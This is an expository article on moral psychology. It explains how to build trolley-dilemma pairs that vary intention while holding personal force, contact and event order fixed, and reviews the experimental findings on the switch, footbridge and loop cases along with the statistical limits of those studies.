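# Building moral dilemma pairs that vary intention and hold personal force, contact and event order fixed

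## What differs between the switch case and the footbridge case?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about whether a person may cause one death to prevent several. Philippa Foot devised the original case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson reworked it in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Moral psychologists later turned such cases into experiments. They give people a short story, ask whether an act in it is permissible, then change something in the story and see whether the answers change. They have studied the role of intention this way, by testing whether people judge a death more harshly when the agent (the person in the story who has to choose) uses it to save others than when the agent merely foresees it. A fair test needs two stories that differ only in that respect. The switch and footbridge cases, the two most famous trolley stories, also differ in several other ways.

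In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. The agent can turn it onto a side track, where it would kill one person who also cannot get away.

In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, but there is no side track. The agent stands on a bridge over the track, next to a large man with a heavy backpack. Only a very heavy weight will stop the trolley, and the man is the only such weight within reach. If the agent pushes him off, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five.

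Most people accept the act in the switch case and reject the one in the footbridge case. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested both cases on visitors to a website and compared only each visitor's first answer, so that one dilemma could not influence the judgment of another. Among 2,646 people, 89% of those who read the switch case called the act permissible, against 11% of those who read the footbridge case. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, give 85% and 12% as typical figures. Hauser and colleagues calculated that a sample of 22 people would reveal a gap as wide as theirs 95% of the time. The gap appeared in every age, religious, educational and national group large enough to test, though nearly all the respondents lived in English-speaking countries.

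In both cases one person dies and five are saved, so the number of lives cannot explain the gap. The best-known explanation is the principle of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this principle, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm, and the agent must have no less harmful way to achieve it.

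The principle fits both verdicts, and it also applies outside trolley cases. Feltz and May point out that many countries forbid doctors to kill a dying patient in order to end suffering but let them give palliative care that they know will hasten death. If ordinary people draw the same line without having studied the principle, we would learn something about how moral judgment works. The switch and footbridge verdicts don't establish that they do, because the two stories also differ in other ways.

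### Seven features that change together

| Feature | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Death is a side effect | Death is a means |
| Personal force | No | Yes |
| Contact | No | Yes |
| Distance between agent and victim | Far | Within arm's reach |
| Existing threat redirected | Yes | No |
| What the agent acts on | The trolley | The victim |
| Event order | Act, rescue, harm | Act, harm, rescue |

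**Intention** here means whether the harm is part of the agent's plan (a means case) or only a foreseen result of it (a side-effect case). The rescue depends on the harm to the victim in a means case but would work without it in a side-effect case. Thomson's test is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts, and ask whether the agent could still save the five. The agent could do so in the switch case, because the trolley would still turn onto the side track, but not in the footbridge case, because nothing else can stop the trolley. Thomson thought the test treated the agent's means too simply, and used a looped side track to explain why.

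The footbridge death is not clearly intended. The agent needs a heavy body in the trolley's path but does not need the man to die; if he somehow survived the collision, the plan would still have worked. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. Experimenters mostly use a coarser criterion, under which the footbridge is a means case because the collision itself is a grave harm and the rescue depends on it.

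**Personal force** is force that the agent's muscles apply directly to the victim. The term comes from Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), *Pushing moral buttons*. Pushing a man with one's hands counts, as does pushing him with a pole, because a rigid object transmits the force of the muscles. Shooting him does not count, because an explosion drives the bullet. Dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever does not count either, because gravity makes him fall and the agent's muscles move only the lever. Greene and colleagues leave open whether throwing something at a person, or pulling him, counts as personal force.

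**Contact** means that the agent's body touches the victim's body. A man who shoves another with a pole applies personal force without contact. **Distance** is how far apart the two stand. An agent who opens a trapdoor with a switch right beside the victim is close to him but neither touches nor pushes him. If the switch is at the far end of the bridge, the agent is no longer close to him either.

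**Redirecting an existing threat** means sending a danger that is already under way towards somebody else. In the switch case, the trolley is about to kill people whatever the agent does, and the agent changes only whom it kills. In the footbridge case, the man is in no danger until the agent pushes him, so the push creates a new threat. The two cases also differ in whether the agent **acts on the threat or on the victim**. The psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich have argued that people react to whether the agent intervenes on the trolley or on the man. This feature can vary separately from redirection. For example, an agent who blows up the trolley with a charge whose blast kills a passer-by acts on the threat without redirecting it.

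**Event order** is the order in which the act, the harm and the rescue happen. In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves their track, before it reaches the one person. In the footbridge case, the trolley must hit the man before it stops.

Double effect concerns **causal structure**, meaning which event produces which, and this is easy to confuse with order in time. One traditional formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, requires the good effect to follow from the act at least as immediately as the bad one "in the order of causality, though not necessarily in the order of time". Causal structure still limits the possible order in time. Causes come before their effects, so in a means case the harm has to come before the rescue, while in a side-effect case it can come before or after. For example, a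 man who must cross a narrow bridge to reach the switch might knock someone off it on the way. The harm then comes before the rescue but does not contribute to it.

The stories that people read also differ in details beyond these seven features. In the texts of Hauser and colleagues, the agent in the switch case is a woman called Denise, a passenger on the runaway train. The agent in the footbridge case is a man called Frank, who is not on the train and who "knows trains". Such differences in role can matter. For example, Thomson replaced the driver in Foot's version with a bystander because a driver who does nothing still runs his trolley into the five, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die.

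Readers may also find the footbridge story less believable. They can doubt that a man's body would stop a train, and may condemn the push because it looks futile. This doubt seems to explain only a little of the difference in ratings between the two cases. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, reports that allowing for people's real-world expectations shrinks that difference by only about 10%.

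### Why two cases cannot separate the features

A confound is a feature that changes together with the one under study, so nobody can separate their effects. In the classic pair, every other feature in the table is a confound for intention. Feltz and May raise this problem for contact in particular, since the agent on the footbridge kills as a means and also does so violently and at close quarters.

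The switch and footbridge cases cover only two of the eight possible combinations of three features: whether the harm is a means, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent touches the victim. The switch case has none of these features and the footbridge case has all three. Several of the other six combinations are easy to construct. If the agent pushes the man with a pole, the harm is a means and involves personal force but no contact. If the agent drops him through a trapdoor from a distance, the harm is a means but involves neither personal force nor contact. If the agent knocks someone off the bridge on the way to the switch, the harm involves personal force and contact but is not a means. All seven features would give 128 combinations, although some are impossible, because an agent cannot touch a victim from far away.

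A factorial design uses every combination of two or more features, so an experimenter can estimate the effect of each. The table below illustrates what the extra cases add. It leaves out contact and combines only intention and personal force, which makes four cases. The two outer columns give the approval figures that Hauser and colleagues measured for the classic pair. The figures in the two middle columns are invented and show four of the many possible results for the missing cases.

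| What drives approval | Side effect, no force (switch) | Side effect, force | Means, no force | Means, force (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force alone | 89% | 11% | 89% | 11% |
| Intention alone | 89% | 89% | 11% | 11% |
| Each lowers it separately | 89% | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| Only the two together | 89% | 89% | 89% | 11% |

Anyone who runs only the classic pair sees 89% and 11% in all four situations. In the situation where force accounts for the entire 78-point gap, intention makes no difference, so the gap is not evidence about double effect.

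The main effect of a feature is the difference it makes, averaged over the settings of the other features. When only force affects approval, force has a main effect of 78 points and intention has a main effect of zero. When the two features lower approval separately, each has a main effect of 39 points. The main effects are also 39 points each when only the combination lowers approval, but force then lowers approval by 78 points in a means case and not at all in a side-effect case. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present, and detecting it takes all four combinations of the two features. Greene and colleagues used a design of this kind with intention and personal force.

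A minimal pair is two scenarios that differ in one feature and in as few words as possible, such as a push by hand and the same push with a pole. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) took a similar approach in their dilemmas, changing one factor at a time and holding the others constant. A good minimal pair removes the confounds, but it measures the effect of a feature only against the background that the two scenarios share. If pushing by hand and pushing with a pole get the same verdict when the victim is a means, they might still get different verdicts when his death is a side effect.

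Hauser and colleagues asked people who had accepted the switch and rejected the push to explain their answers. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any real difference between the two stories and based the judgment on it, which was a very low bar. They excluded 267 of 597 answers, which were blank or added assumptions, and only 30% of the remaining 330 were sufficient. People who gave sufficient explanations typically cited different things: that the death was a means, that the push created a new threat, or that pushing was more personal than turning a train. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008), the same group acknowledged that so many differences at once may have confused people. That was one reason they turned to a pair on a looped track, where the agent throws a switch in both versions.

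The same limits apply to testing an AI system. Suppose a language model accepts the switch and rejects the push. The tester has learned that its verdict changes between two texts, but not why. The model might be responding to the use of a person as a means, the physical push, the order of events, or the word "shove". It might also be repeating the usual verdicts on two cases that philosophers have discussed in print for decades. These explanations can predict different verdicts on a new case. For example, a model that responds only to pushing could well approve a plan that kills a person as a means at the press of a button.

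## Can intention be varied by changing only what stops the trolley?

To isolate intention, an experimenter needs a means case in which the agent does no more to the victim than the agent in the switch case does. Thomson described one in *The Trolley Problem*. She took the switch case, where the side track leads away from the five (a "dead-end side-track" in the 2013 blog post *How subtly do philosophers analyze*), and bent the side track into a loop that rejoins the main track on the far side of the five. A trolley that takes the loop would come round and kill them from the other direction, but a man standing on the loop is heavy enough to stop it.

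As before, the agent throws the switch and the trolley kills one man, but the rescue now depends on the man's presence. If he vanished just before the agent acted, the trolley would complete the loop and kill the five. By the vanishing test, the loop case is therefore a means case like the footbridge. Thomson still thought the agent may turn the trolley, because a few extra yards of track cannot make a major moral difference. If she is right, it is sometimes permissible to use one person's body to save five, and the doctrine of double effect does not explain why the push is wrong. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2012) describes the case as her challenge to that doctrine.

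An experiment needs a second case to compare with the loop case. The legal scholar John Mikhail supplied one in his 2000 doctoral thesis by putting a heavy weight on the loop, just behind the man. The trolley kills the man, then hits the weight and stops. The weight would stop the trolley even if the man weren't there, so his death is a side effect. Below, "the loop pair" means both cases, and "the weight version" means the second.

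### What the pair holds fixed

| Feature | Loop case | Weight version |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Throws a switch | Throws a switch |
| Distance from the victim | Far | Far |
| Personal force | None | None |
| Contact | None | None |
| Existing threat redirected | Yes | Yes |
| Event order | Act, harm, rescue | Act, harm, rescue |
| What stops the trolley | The man's body | The weight behind him |
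| If the man were absent | The five would die | The five would live |
| Objects on the loop | A man | A man and a weight |

The pair removes most of the confounds in the switch and footbridge cases. One of these is event order, which stays fixed because the trolley strikes the man before it stops in both versions.

Two of the remaining differences are intended. To make the man's body a means in only one story, an author has to change what stops the trolley, and therefore what would happen if the man were absent. That change adds an object to the weight version, which gives readers one more thing to picture. The object also makes the rescue easier to believe, because a heavy weight is more likely than a human body to stop a runaway trolley. Doubts about whether the rescue would work could therefore lower approval of the loop case more than approval of the weight version.

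Greene and colleagues tried to correct for such doubts. After each reader judged a dilemma, the researchers asked how likely it was that the real-world outcome would match the story, be worse, or be better. Readers who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings, and the researchers adjusted the ratings for these expectations. They warned that readers might have formed the expectations after the fact to rationalise their judgments.

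Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If they accept that a man's body can stop a trolley, they may assume it would do so in the weight version too, before the trolley reached the weight. The man's death would then seem useful in both versions. The text has to make clear that his body would not be enough to stop the trolley in the weight version, but this adds another difference between the two men.

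### The results disagree

Hauser and colleagues tested the pair on the same website as their switch and footbridge cases. The agent was Ned in the loop case and Oscar in the weight case. Among 2,612 people, again counting only first answers, 56% called Ned's act permissible and 72% called Oscar's act permissible. The researchers concluded that people, as a group, use the principle of double effect.

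The 16-point gap is much smaller than the 78-point gap between the switch and the footbridge. The researchers found it in all 16 subgroups that were large enough to test, which they defined by religion, education, age, gender and exposure to moral philosophy. It was larger among the 582 people with some exposure to moral philosophy (25 points, 53% against 78%) than among the 2,030 with none (13 points, 57% against 70%). People who have studied the distinction may be more likely to apply it.

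In the same study, 89% approved in the switch case, 17 points more than in the weight version. In both cases the death is a side effect and the agent redirects a train without touching anyone. Some other difference between the stories, such as the track layout, event order, agent's role or wording, was therefore enough to produce a gap as large as the 16 points between Ned and Oscar, so an uncontrolled detail could be mistaken for an effect of intention.

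Other researchers have tested the pair with a yes-or-no question. Feltz and May collected four sets of results: Mikhail's, those of Hauser and colleagues, an experiment that Zimmerman reported in 2013, and an unpublished one by May.

| Study | Approve, loop case | Approve, weight version | Gap | Log odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% | 14 points | 0.58 (0.12 to 1.03) |
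| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% | 16 points | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.87) |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0.77 (−0.51 to 2.05) |
| May | 77% | 77% | 0 | 0.00 (−0.95 to 0.95) |

The last column measures the same gap on a scale that allows for sample size. The odds of approval are the number who approve divided by the number who do not. For Hauser and colleagues, the odds were about twice as high in the weight version (72 to 28) as in the loop case (56 to 44). The logarithm of the ratio of these odds is 0.70, and zero would mean no difference. The interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

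May's result differs from the earlier ones but is compatible with them, because his interval runs from −0.95 to 0.95 and so includes 0.70. An interval that wide corresponds to about 50 readers per version. With so few readers, a study could find equal percentages even if the true gap were as large as the one Hauser and colleagues found.

The Zimmerman row is inconsistent, because equal percentages should give a log odds ratio of zero, yet Feltz and May plot 0.77. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different data. Feltz and May also plot a Zimmerman comparison that used a rating scale and found a difference of zero. Zimmerman's result is weak evidence until somebody traces the discrepancy.

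Approval of the loop case also varies widely, from 48% to 89%, so differences in the samples, the texts or both changed approval by much more than the effect under study. Where 89% approve of the loop case, approval of the weight version cannot be much higher.

### The "heavy object"

Waldmann and Dieterich offered an explanation for the gap that does not involve intention, and Greene and colleagues adopted it. They pointed out that the earlier loop text called the victim a heavy object and the text of the weight version did not.

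In the appendix to the study by Hauser and colleagues, Ned's and Oscar's stories both first describe a heavy object on the side track that will slow the train if the train hits it, giving the five time to escape. Ned's story then continues, "Unfortunately, the heavy object is a man", while in Oscar's story a man is standing in front of the heavy object. Readers of Ned's story therefore first read about the victim as an object and only then learn that he is a person. They may disapprove because of that description, whatever they think about using people as means.

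The phrase also makes it unusually clear that the man in the loop case does the job of a heavy object, which readers might overlook in a more neutral text. If so, deleting the phrase would remove a confound but also the cue that let readers notice the intended difference. A null result with neutral wording could then mean either that people do not care whether the man is a means or that they did not realise he was one. Distinguishing these explanations requires a manipulation check that asks readers whether the five would have survived without the man.

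Oscar's story also includes two details missing from Ned's, that the driver faints and that the train is moving very fast. Hauser and colleagues nevertheless described the stories as identical in phrasing apart from the critical difference. The extra details probably matter less than the heavy object, but they mean the stories are not a minimal pair.

Neither text mentions a loop. In both, the switch will "temporarily" turn the train onto a side track, and readers must infer from that word that the train will come back. A diagram would help, but the paper is inconsistent about whether subjects had one. According to the methods section, a diagram appeared next to these two stories, but according to a figure caption, subjects did not receive the diagrams. Without one, readers may not have understood how an object on a side track could affect the safety of five people elsewhere.

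### What the null results are worth

Greene and colleagues tested the pair with their own texts and diagrams, as half of a larger design that also varied personal force. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, gave each person one dilemma, and asked for a rating of moral acceptability on a nine-point scale. They gave the loop case to 152 people and the weight version to 74. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the researchers described the two dilemmas as equivalent. They reported that this result contradicted those of Mikhail and of Hauser and colleagues but agreed with that of Waldmann and Dieterich.

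A null result is informative only if the experiment had a high probability of detecting a real effect, which is called its power. Greene and colleagues claim a power of 0.97 to detect a small effect (d = 0.2, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between average ratings).

The group sizes are enough to check this claim. The expected value of the test statistic is the effect size multiplied by a term that depends on the two groups:

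0.2 × √(152 × 74 / (152 + 74)) = 0.2 × 7.05 = 1.41

A two-sided test at the usual 5% level needs a statistic of at least 1.96. If the statistic varies around 1.41 with a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 1.96 about 29% of the time, so the power is about 0.29. A one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, needs 1.645 and has a power of about 0.41. Adjusting for readers' expectations could raise these figures a little by removing some of the noise, but not to 0.97. A two-sided test would need about 740 people per version to reach that power.

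The footnote's wording may explain its power claim. It refers to an effect "trending weakly (p < 0.95)" in the predicted direction. If 0.95 is a misprint for 0.05, the power figure is wrong. Otherwise the claim means little, because a two-sided p-value falls below 0.95 in 95% of experiments even when the two dilemmas are exactly equivalent. Either way, the experiment would miss a true effect of 0.2 about seven times out of ten.

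The null result from Greene and colleagues is still informative. Feltz and May put the standardised difference in this experiment at −0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.26. Multiplying the log odds ratio from Hauser and colleagues by 0.55, a standard conversion, gives a difference of about 0.39, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.48, which does not overlap the first. The conversion is approximate because it compares yes-or-no answers with ratings. Greene and colleagues had a power of nearly 0.8 to detect an effect of 0.39, so their result is evidence against an effect of that size with their texts, but it is compatible with an effect half as large.

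Waldmann and Dieterich's result is less conclusive. Feltz and May give a difference of 0.11 for it, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.54, which is consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as the one Hauser and colleagues found.

The wording confound could explain why Greene and colleagues found a much smaller effect than Hauser and colleagues. Their experiment does not establish this, because they changed the text, the sample, the response scale and the way people took part all at once. To measure the effect of the phrase, they would have needed to give some readers the "heavy object" version of the loop case and others a neutral version, with everything else the same. Feltz and May think the studies that found no effect most likely had too few participants, and their pooled estimates for cases without contact (discussed later) are relevant to this.

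### Is the man on the loop a means at all?

So far the loop case has counted as a means case because the rescue depends on the man's body. Some philosophers deny that this dependence is enough to make it one. Frances Kamm distinguishes doing something *in order to* bring about an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Suppose a woman wants to give a party for fun but would not if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but making them feel indebted is not one of her aims.

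Kamm applies this to the loop case, where turning the trolley removes the danger the five now face but creates a new one, since the trolley could come round the loop and hit them. The man's body will prevent that by stopping the trolley. On her account, the agent may turn the trolley because the man will be hit, without intending to hit him. Kamm calls the principle behind this the doctrine of triple effect, since it adds a third category of effect to the intended and the merely foreseen.

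Michael Otsuka argues against Kamm's defence of turning the trolley. The argument for calling the man a means is that the five gain nothing from the turn unless the trolley hits him, since it would otherwise reach them by a longer route. A plan to save them by throwing the switch therefore seems to include the collision, just as a plan to save them by pushing a man off a bridge does.

The two stories in the loop pair differ in causal structure, because the man's body stops the trolley in only one of them. Whether the agent's intention also differs depends on whether Otsuka or Kamm is right. The coarse criterion that most experimenters use answers this question by definition, but ordinary readers may not apply it. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, complains that psychologists who attribute double effect to ordinary people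 have said surprisingly little about how its central distinction works.

There is some evidence that people treat the loop victim differently from other victims who serve as means. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) concedes that personal force and the means/side-effect distinction together do not explain why people judge the loop case differently from footbridge cases in which the agent uses a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor. In all of these cases, the man's body stops the trolley and the agent applies no personal force. One possible explanation is that people do not see the man on the loop as a means. Greene and colleagues had earlier suggested another, that dropping someone onto the tracks is a further intentional harm. Unlike the loop case, the trapdoor cases also create a new threat to the victim.

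Readers' own explanations are little help. Hauser and colleagues found 68 people who had approved of Oscar's act but not Ned's. After exclusions like those for the classic pair, 23 explanations remained, and only three were sufficient. With so few, the researchers could say only that between 2% and 34% of such people could justify their answers.

### The order in which people read the cases

Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues found that people approved less of turning the trolley in the loop case when they had just judged the footbridge push than when they had just judged the switch case. Thomson used her own verdict on the loop case as evidence against double effect. If the preceding case can change such verdicts, they are a less secure basis for a philosophical argument, and a single approval figure for the loop case is hard to interpret without knowing which case came before it.

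Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order changes judgments only of acts that people normally accept, and only when the preceding case involves an act they reject. Their experiment largely confirmed this pattern. On this account, presenting the push first can lower approval of the loop case, but presenting the loop case first should not raise approval of the push. Expertise does not seem to protect against order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recall their earlier finding that the order of familiar dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's.

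A related problem arises when the same person reads both halves of the loop pair. Only 5.8% of people who judged Ned and Oscar in a single session gave different verdicts, although there was a 16-point gap between separate groups. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people who read two such similar stories in a row repeat their answer.

The researchers tried to get around this by contacting people again after an average of 20 weeks and giving them the other story. Of the 207 who replied, 33% approved of Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. The researchers had contacted only people whose first answer already fitted half of that pattern, so the figure doesn't estimate how common the pattern is in the general population. It also includes people who had changed their minds in the meantime. Counting people who switched the other way, accepting Ned's act and rejecting Oscar's, would have shown how common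 such changes were, but the selection excluded them, so the comparison of first answers is better evidence.

### The loop case in 42 countries

The largest dataset on the loop case comes from the Moral Machine, a website built to study the ethics of self-driving cars, which also had a "Classic" mode with the switch, loop and footbridge cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people in ten languages, using only countries where at least 200 people had judged all three cases. Each visitor saw the cases in random order, with pictures and a short text, and chose what "the man in blue" should do.

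Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between switch and loop was small and was more uniform among countries with larger samples, while the gap between loop and footbridge varied more from country to country.

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) had earlier collected judgments of the same three cases in 19 countries for *Many Labs 2*. Awad and colleagues report that people significantly preferred the switch to the loop in 11 of those countries. The difference went the same way in six more and the opposite way in the two with the smallest samples, but it was not significant in any of these eight.

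The people who used the website were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. This may help explain why approval of the footbridge push was much higher than the 11% that Hauser and colleagues found, though the question also differed. The unusual sample matters less for the ranking of the cases, since the same people judged all three.

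The man's body stops the trolley in both the loop and footbridge cases, but approval is 21 points lower for the footbridge. That difference can't be due to using him as a means, since both cases do so. Force, contact, distance and the creation of a new threat could each help explain it.

The nine-point difference between the switch and loop cases is harder to interpret, because the man's role, the track layout and the event order all change together. Awad and colleagues did not include a weight version, so their loop case has no minimal pair. Their data cannot separate people's reaction to using the man as a means from their reaction to a loop on which he dies before the five are safe.

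## Can intention change while the sequence of events stays the same?

The loop pair keeps the order of events fixed but changes which event causes which. To change only the agent's intention, a writer has to control the order of events and their causes separately.

In a means case, the events form a chain in which the act causes the harm and the harm causes the rescue. In a side-effect case, they form a fork in which the act causes the rescue and the harm separately.

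| | What causes what | Possible orders in time |
|---|---|---|
| Means case | Act → harm → rescue | Harm before rescue |
| Side-effect case | Act → rescue, and act → harm | Harm before, during or after rescue |

In the switch case, the harm comes after the rescue. If an agent blows up the trolley and the blast kills a passer-by, the harm and the rescue happen together. The philosophical paper *Objective Double Effect* gives an example in which the harm comes first. A driver runs over a person trapped on a road because there is no other way to save five people from drowning. The death does not help the rescue, since the driver would reach the five just as well on an empty road. The paper still describes this act as seeming about as abhorrent as the footbridge push.

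An author can therefore match the order of events by choosing a side-effect case in which the harm comes first. No means case can have the harm last, so a design that crosses event order with intention always lacks one of its four cells. An experimenter can measure the effect of order among side-effect cases, and the effect of intention when the harm comes first, but can't test whether order and intention interact.

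The order of events should stay fixed because it seems to affect judgments separately from intention. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues (2008) found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of the good and bad effects affected whether they classified it as a killing. If the order differs between two stories, a question about whether the agent may "kill" one person could fit one story better than the other.

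Causes can't be matched in the same way. If the harm is a means only when the rescue depends on it, then two stories that differ in whether the harm is a means must also differ in what causes what. The only way to keep the causes fixed is to define a means by the agent's plan instead. Feltz and May do this when they describe a side effect, roughly, as an effect that is neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. The two definitions classify a case the same way as long as the agent understands the situation and acts on that understanding, but differently when the agent is mistaken.

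### Changing the victim's role or the agent's belief

An author can keep the visible events and change the victim's causal role, as the loop pair does. The following story does this without adding an object to either version:

> Poisonous gas is flowing through a vent towards five technicians. Lena can press a button that will send the gas down a corridor instead. Omar is in the corridor, and the gas would kill him in seconds. The corridor leads back to the five, but a door at the far end can close before the gas reaches it. Omar wears a badge that monitors his heart. A gas sensor is on the wall behind him. Lena knows how the door works.

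The means version then adds "The door closes when the badge registers that Omar's heart has stopped." The side-effect version adds "The door closes when the sensor detects the gas." In both versions Lena presses the button, Omar dies, the door closes and the five live. She never touches him or comes near him. If Omar were absent, the five would die in the means version and live in the side-effect version.

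This method changes a fact about the world and leaves readers to infer Lena's plan from it. It also means that Omar's death saves the five in only one version. A reader might dislike that outcome whatever Lena intended, so a difference in verdicts would not prove that readers care about her intention.

The other method keeps every event and cause the same and changes only what the agent believes. Suppose the sensor controls the door in both versions. Lena correctly believes this in one version, but in the other she believes that the badge controls it, so she is counting on Omar's heart to stop. The two texts can differ by a single word.

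In one version, Lena is now wrong about the door, and readers may think her careless. They may also think worse of a person who counts on someone's death, and rate her character when the experimenter wanted them to judge the act. Cushman (2008) describes a long line of research in which adults judge mainly by the intention to produce harm, and may condemn a harmful intention even when no harm follows. Feltz and May restricted their meta-analysis to judgments about what one should do, because earlier work suggested that judgments of blame and punishment follow a different pattern. For a belief pair, "Should Lena press the button?" is therefore a better question than "How much blame does Lena deserve?"

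Even with the better question, people who give the same answer to both versions of a belief pair may have noticed the difference in intention. They may share the view Thomson came to hold, that an agent's intention doesn't bear on whether an act is permissible. On that view, if one Lena may press the button, so may the other, though we might think less of one of them.

Crossing the two methods gives four stories:

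| | Lena believes the badge closes the door | Lena believes the sensor closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| The badge closes it | His death causes the rescue, and she counts on it | His death causes the rescue, but she doesn't count on it |
| The sensor closes it | His death plays no part, but she counts on it | His death plays no part, and she doesn't count on it |

A pair that changes the victim's role consists of the top left and bottom right cells, so the causes and the plan change together. A belief pair consists of two cells in the same row. With all four stories, an experimenter can compare the columns to find the effect of the plan and the rows to find the effect of the causal role. Lena is mistaken in one cell of each row and each column, so the effect of her mistakes cancels out of both comparisons if readers hold the two mistakes against her equally. They might not, since the Lena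 who wrongly trusts the sensor saves the five only because Omar happens to be there, while the Lena who wrongly trusts the badge would have saved them without him.

Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, argues against the standard view that a bystander who turns the trolley onto the loop must be using the man merely as a means. If she is right, the track layout doesn't determine how to label the case, so the text has to state the bystander's plan.

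### Act trees

Mikhail, who added the weight to the loop, also developed a notation that represents time, cause and intention separately. An act tree diagrams what a person does in a single action. It starts with a bodily movement and links each thing the person does to what they bring about by doing it. For example, Lena diverts the gas by pressing the button, and the chain continues up to her goal. Anything on the line between the movement and the goal is a means, and anything that branches off that line is a side effect.

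In the badge version, the main line consists of pressing the button, diverting the gas, stopping Omar's heart, closing the door and saving the five. In the sensor version, triggering the sensor replaces stopping Omar's heart, and killing Omar becomes a branch that starts at "divert the gas" and leads to no further step. An author who draws both trees can check that a pair moves the harm between the branch and the main line and changes as little else as possible.

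Mikhail also intends the trees as a theory of how a reader mentally processes a story. The reader puts the events in time order, works out which caused which, and marks the effects as good or bad. The reader then decides which effects the agent intended and looks for acts that are normally forbidden, such as homicide or battery (harmful contact without consent). The principle of double effect then determines whether such an act may still be permissible.

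Deciding what the agent intended is the hardest part, since dilemma texts seldom state it. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, complain that many theories of moral judgment either ignore this problem or assume an answer to it. They propose that people start by presuming that an agent whose act has a good and a bad effect intends the good one. Readers can drop this presumption when the story gives them reason to. In the badge version, the reason is that the rescue depends on Omar's death. A reader who misses this will probably take the death for a side effect, so a means case has to make the dependence hard to miss.

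In a series of experiments reported in *Action trees and moral judgment*, Knobe found signs that people's moral judgments change the action tree. This is evidence against the view that readers build the tree first and judge it afterwards. People are also more inclined to call a side effect intentional when it is bad, and in a dilemma the side effect is somebody's death. If readers see every death in these stories as intentional, the two versions of a dilemma might look alike to them.

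Feltz and May doubt that this explains why some experiments found no gap in the loop pair. Readers who treated both deaths as intended should have disapproved of both acts, but most people in those experiments approved of both. They also cite three studies of trolley-type cases in which people rated harm caused as a side effect less intentional than harm used as a means.

### Acting on the threat or on the victim

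Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, tested an explanation of the trolley verdicts that leaves out intention. They proposed that people attend to the path of whatever the agent acts on, and compare where it would go with and without the act. When the agent acts on the trolley, people compare a trolley that hits five people with one that hits one person, which favours acting. When the agent acts on the victim, people compare the victim living with the victim dying, and give less weight to the five. Waldmann and Dieterich called this neglect of the five "intervention myopia".

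In their first experiment, 56 students at the University of Göttingen rated what a person in each of four stories should do, from 1 (definitely not act) to 6 (definitely act). About half read versions in which the person acts on the threat, and the rest read versions in which the person acts on the victims.

| Story | Acting on the threat | Acting on the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Redirect it from a bus with ten passengers to a bus with two | Push the bus with two onto the track, in place of the bus with ten |
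| Bomb | Throw it onto a patio, killing one guest instead of nine | Throw one guest onto the bomb |
| Virus | Send it through the ventilation to one patient instead of four | Take one patient's bone marrow, which will paralyse that patient |
| Torpedo | Destroy it, sinking a submarine with three soldiers to save six | Order three soldiers to steer their boat into its path |

In all four stories, the students tended to recommend acting on the threat and to advise against acting on the victims. The difference was very large (d = 1.71 standard deviations). Nobody saw both versions of a story, because pilot work had suggested that readers would notice the similarity and repeat their first verdict.

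The researchers recognised that double effect could explain this result equally well. They described the agent who acts on the victims as using them as a means, whereas the agent who redirects the train, for example, harms people as a side effect. They therefore ran a second experiment with 123 students, who each read one version of the train story with a diagram. They added a version in which the agent redirects the train onto a loop, where the bus with two passengers stops it.

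| Version | Readers | Mean rating (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Train redirected to a side track | 41 | 4.85 (1.01) |
| Train redirected to a loop | 42 | 4.74 (1.01) |
| Bus with two passengers pushed onto the track | 40 | 3.73 (1.62) |

The two versions with a redirected train did not differ significantly. Ratings were more than a point lower when the agent moved the victims, with a standardised difference of 0.83 from the side track and 0.75 from the loop. Distance can't explain the drop, because the agent never touched the bus and instead used a truck to push several cars, which pushed the bus. Waldmann and Dieterich concluded that what the agent acts on, rather than the use of people as means, seems to have caused the effect.

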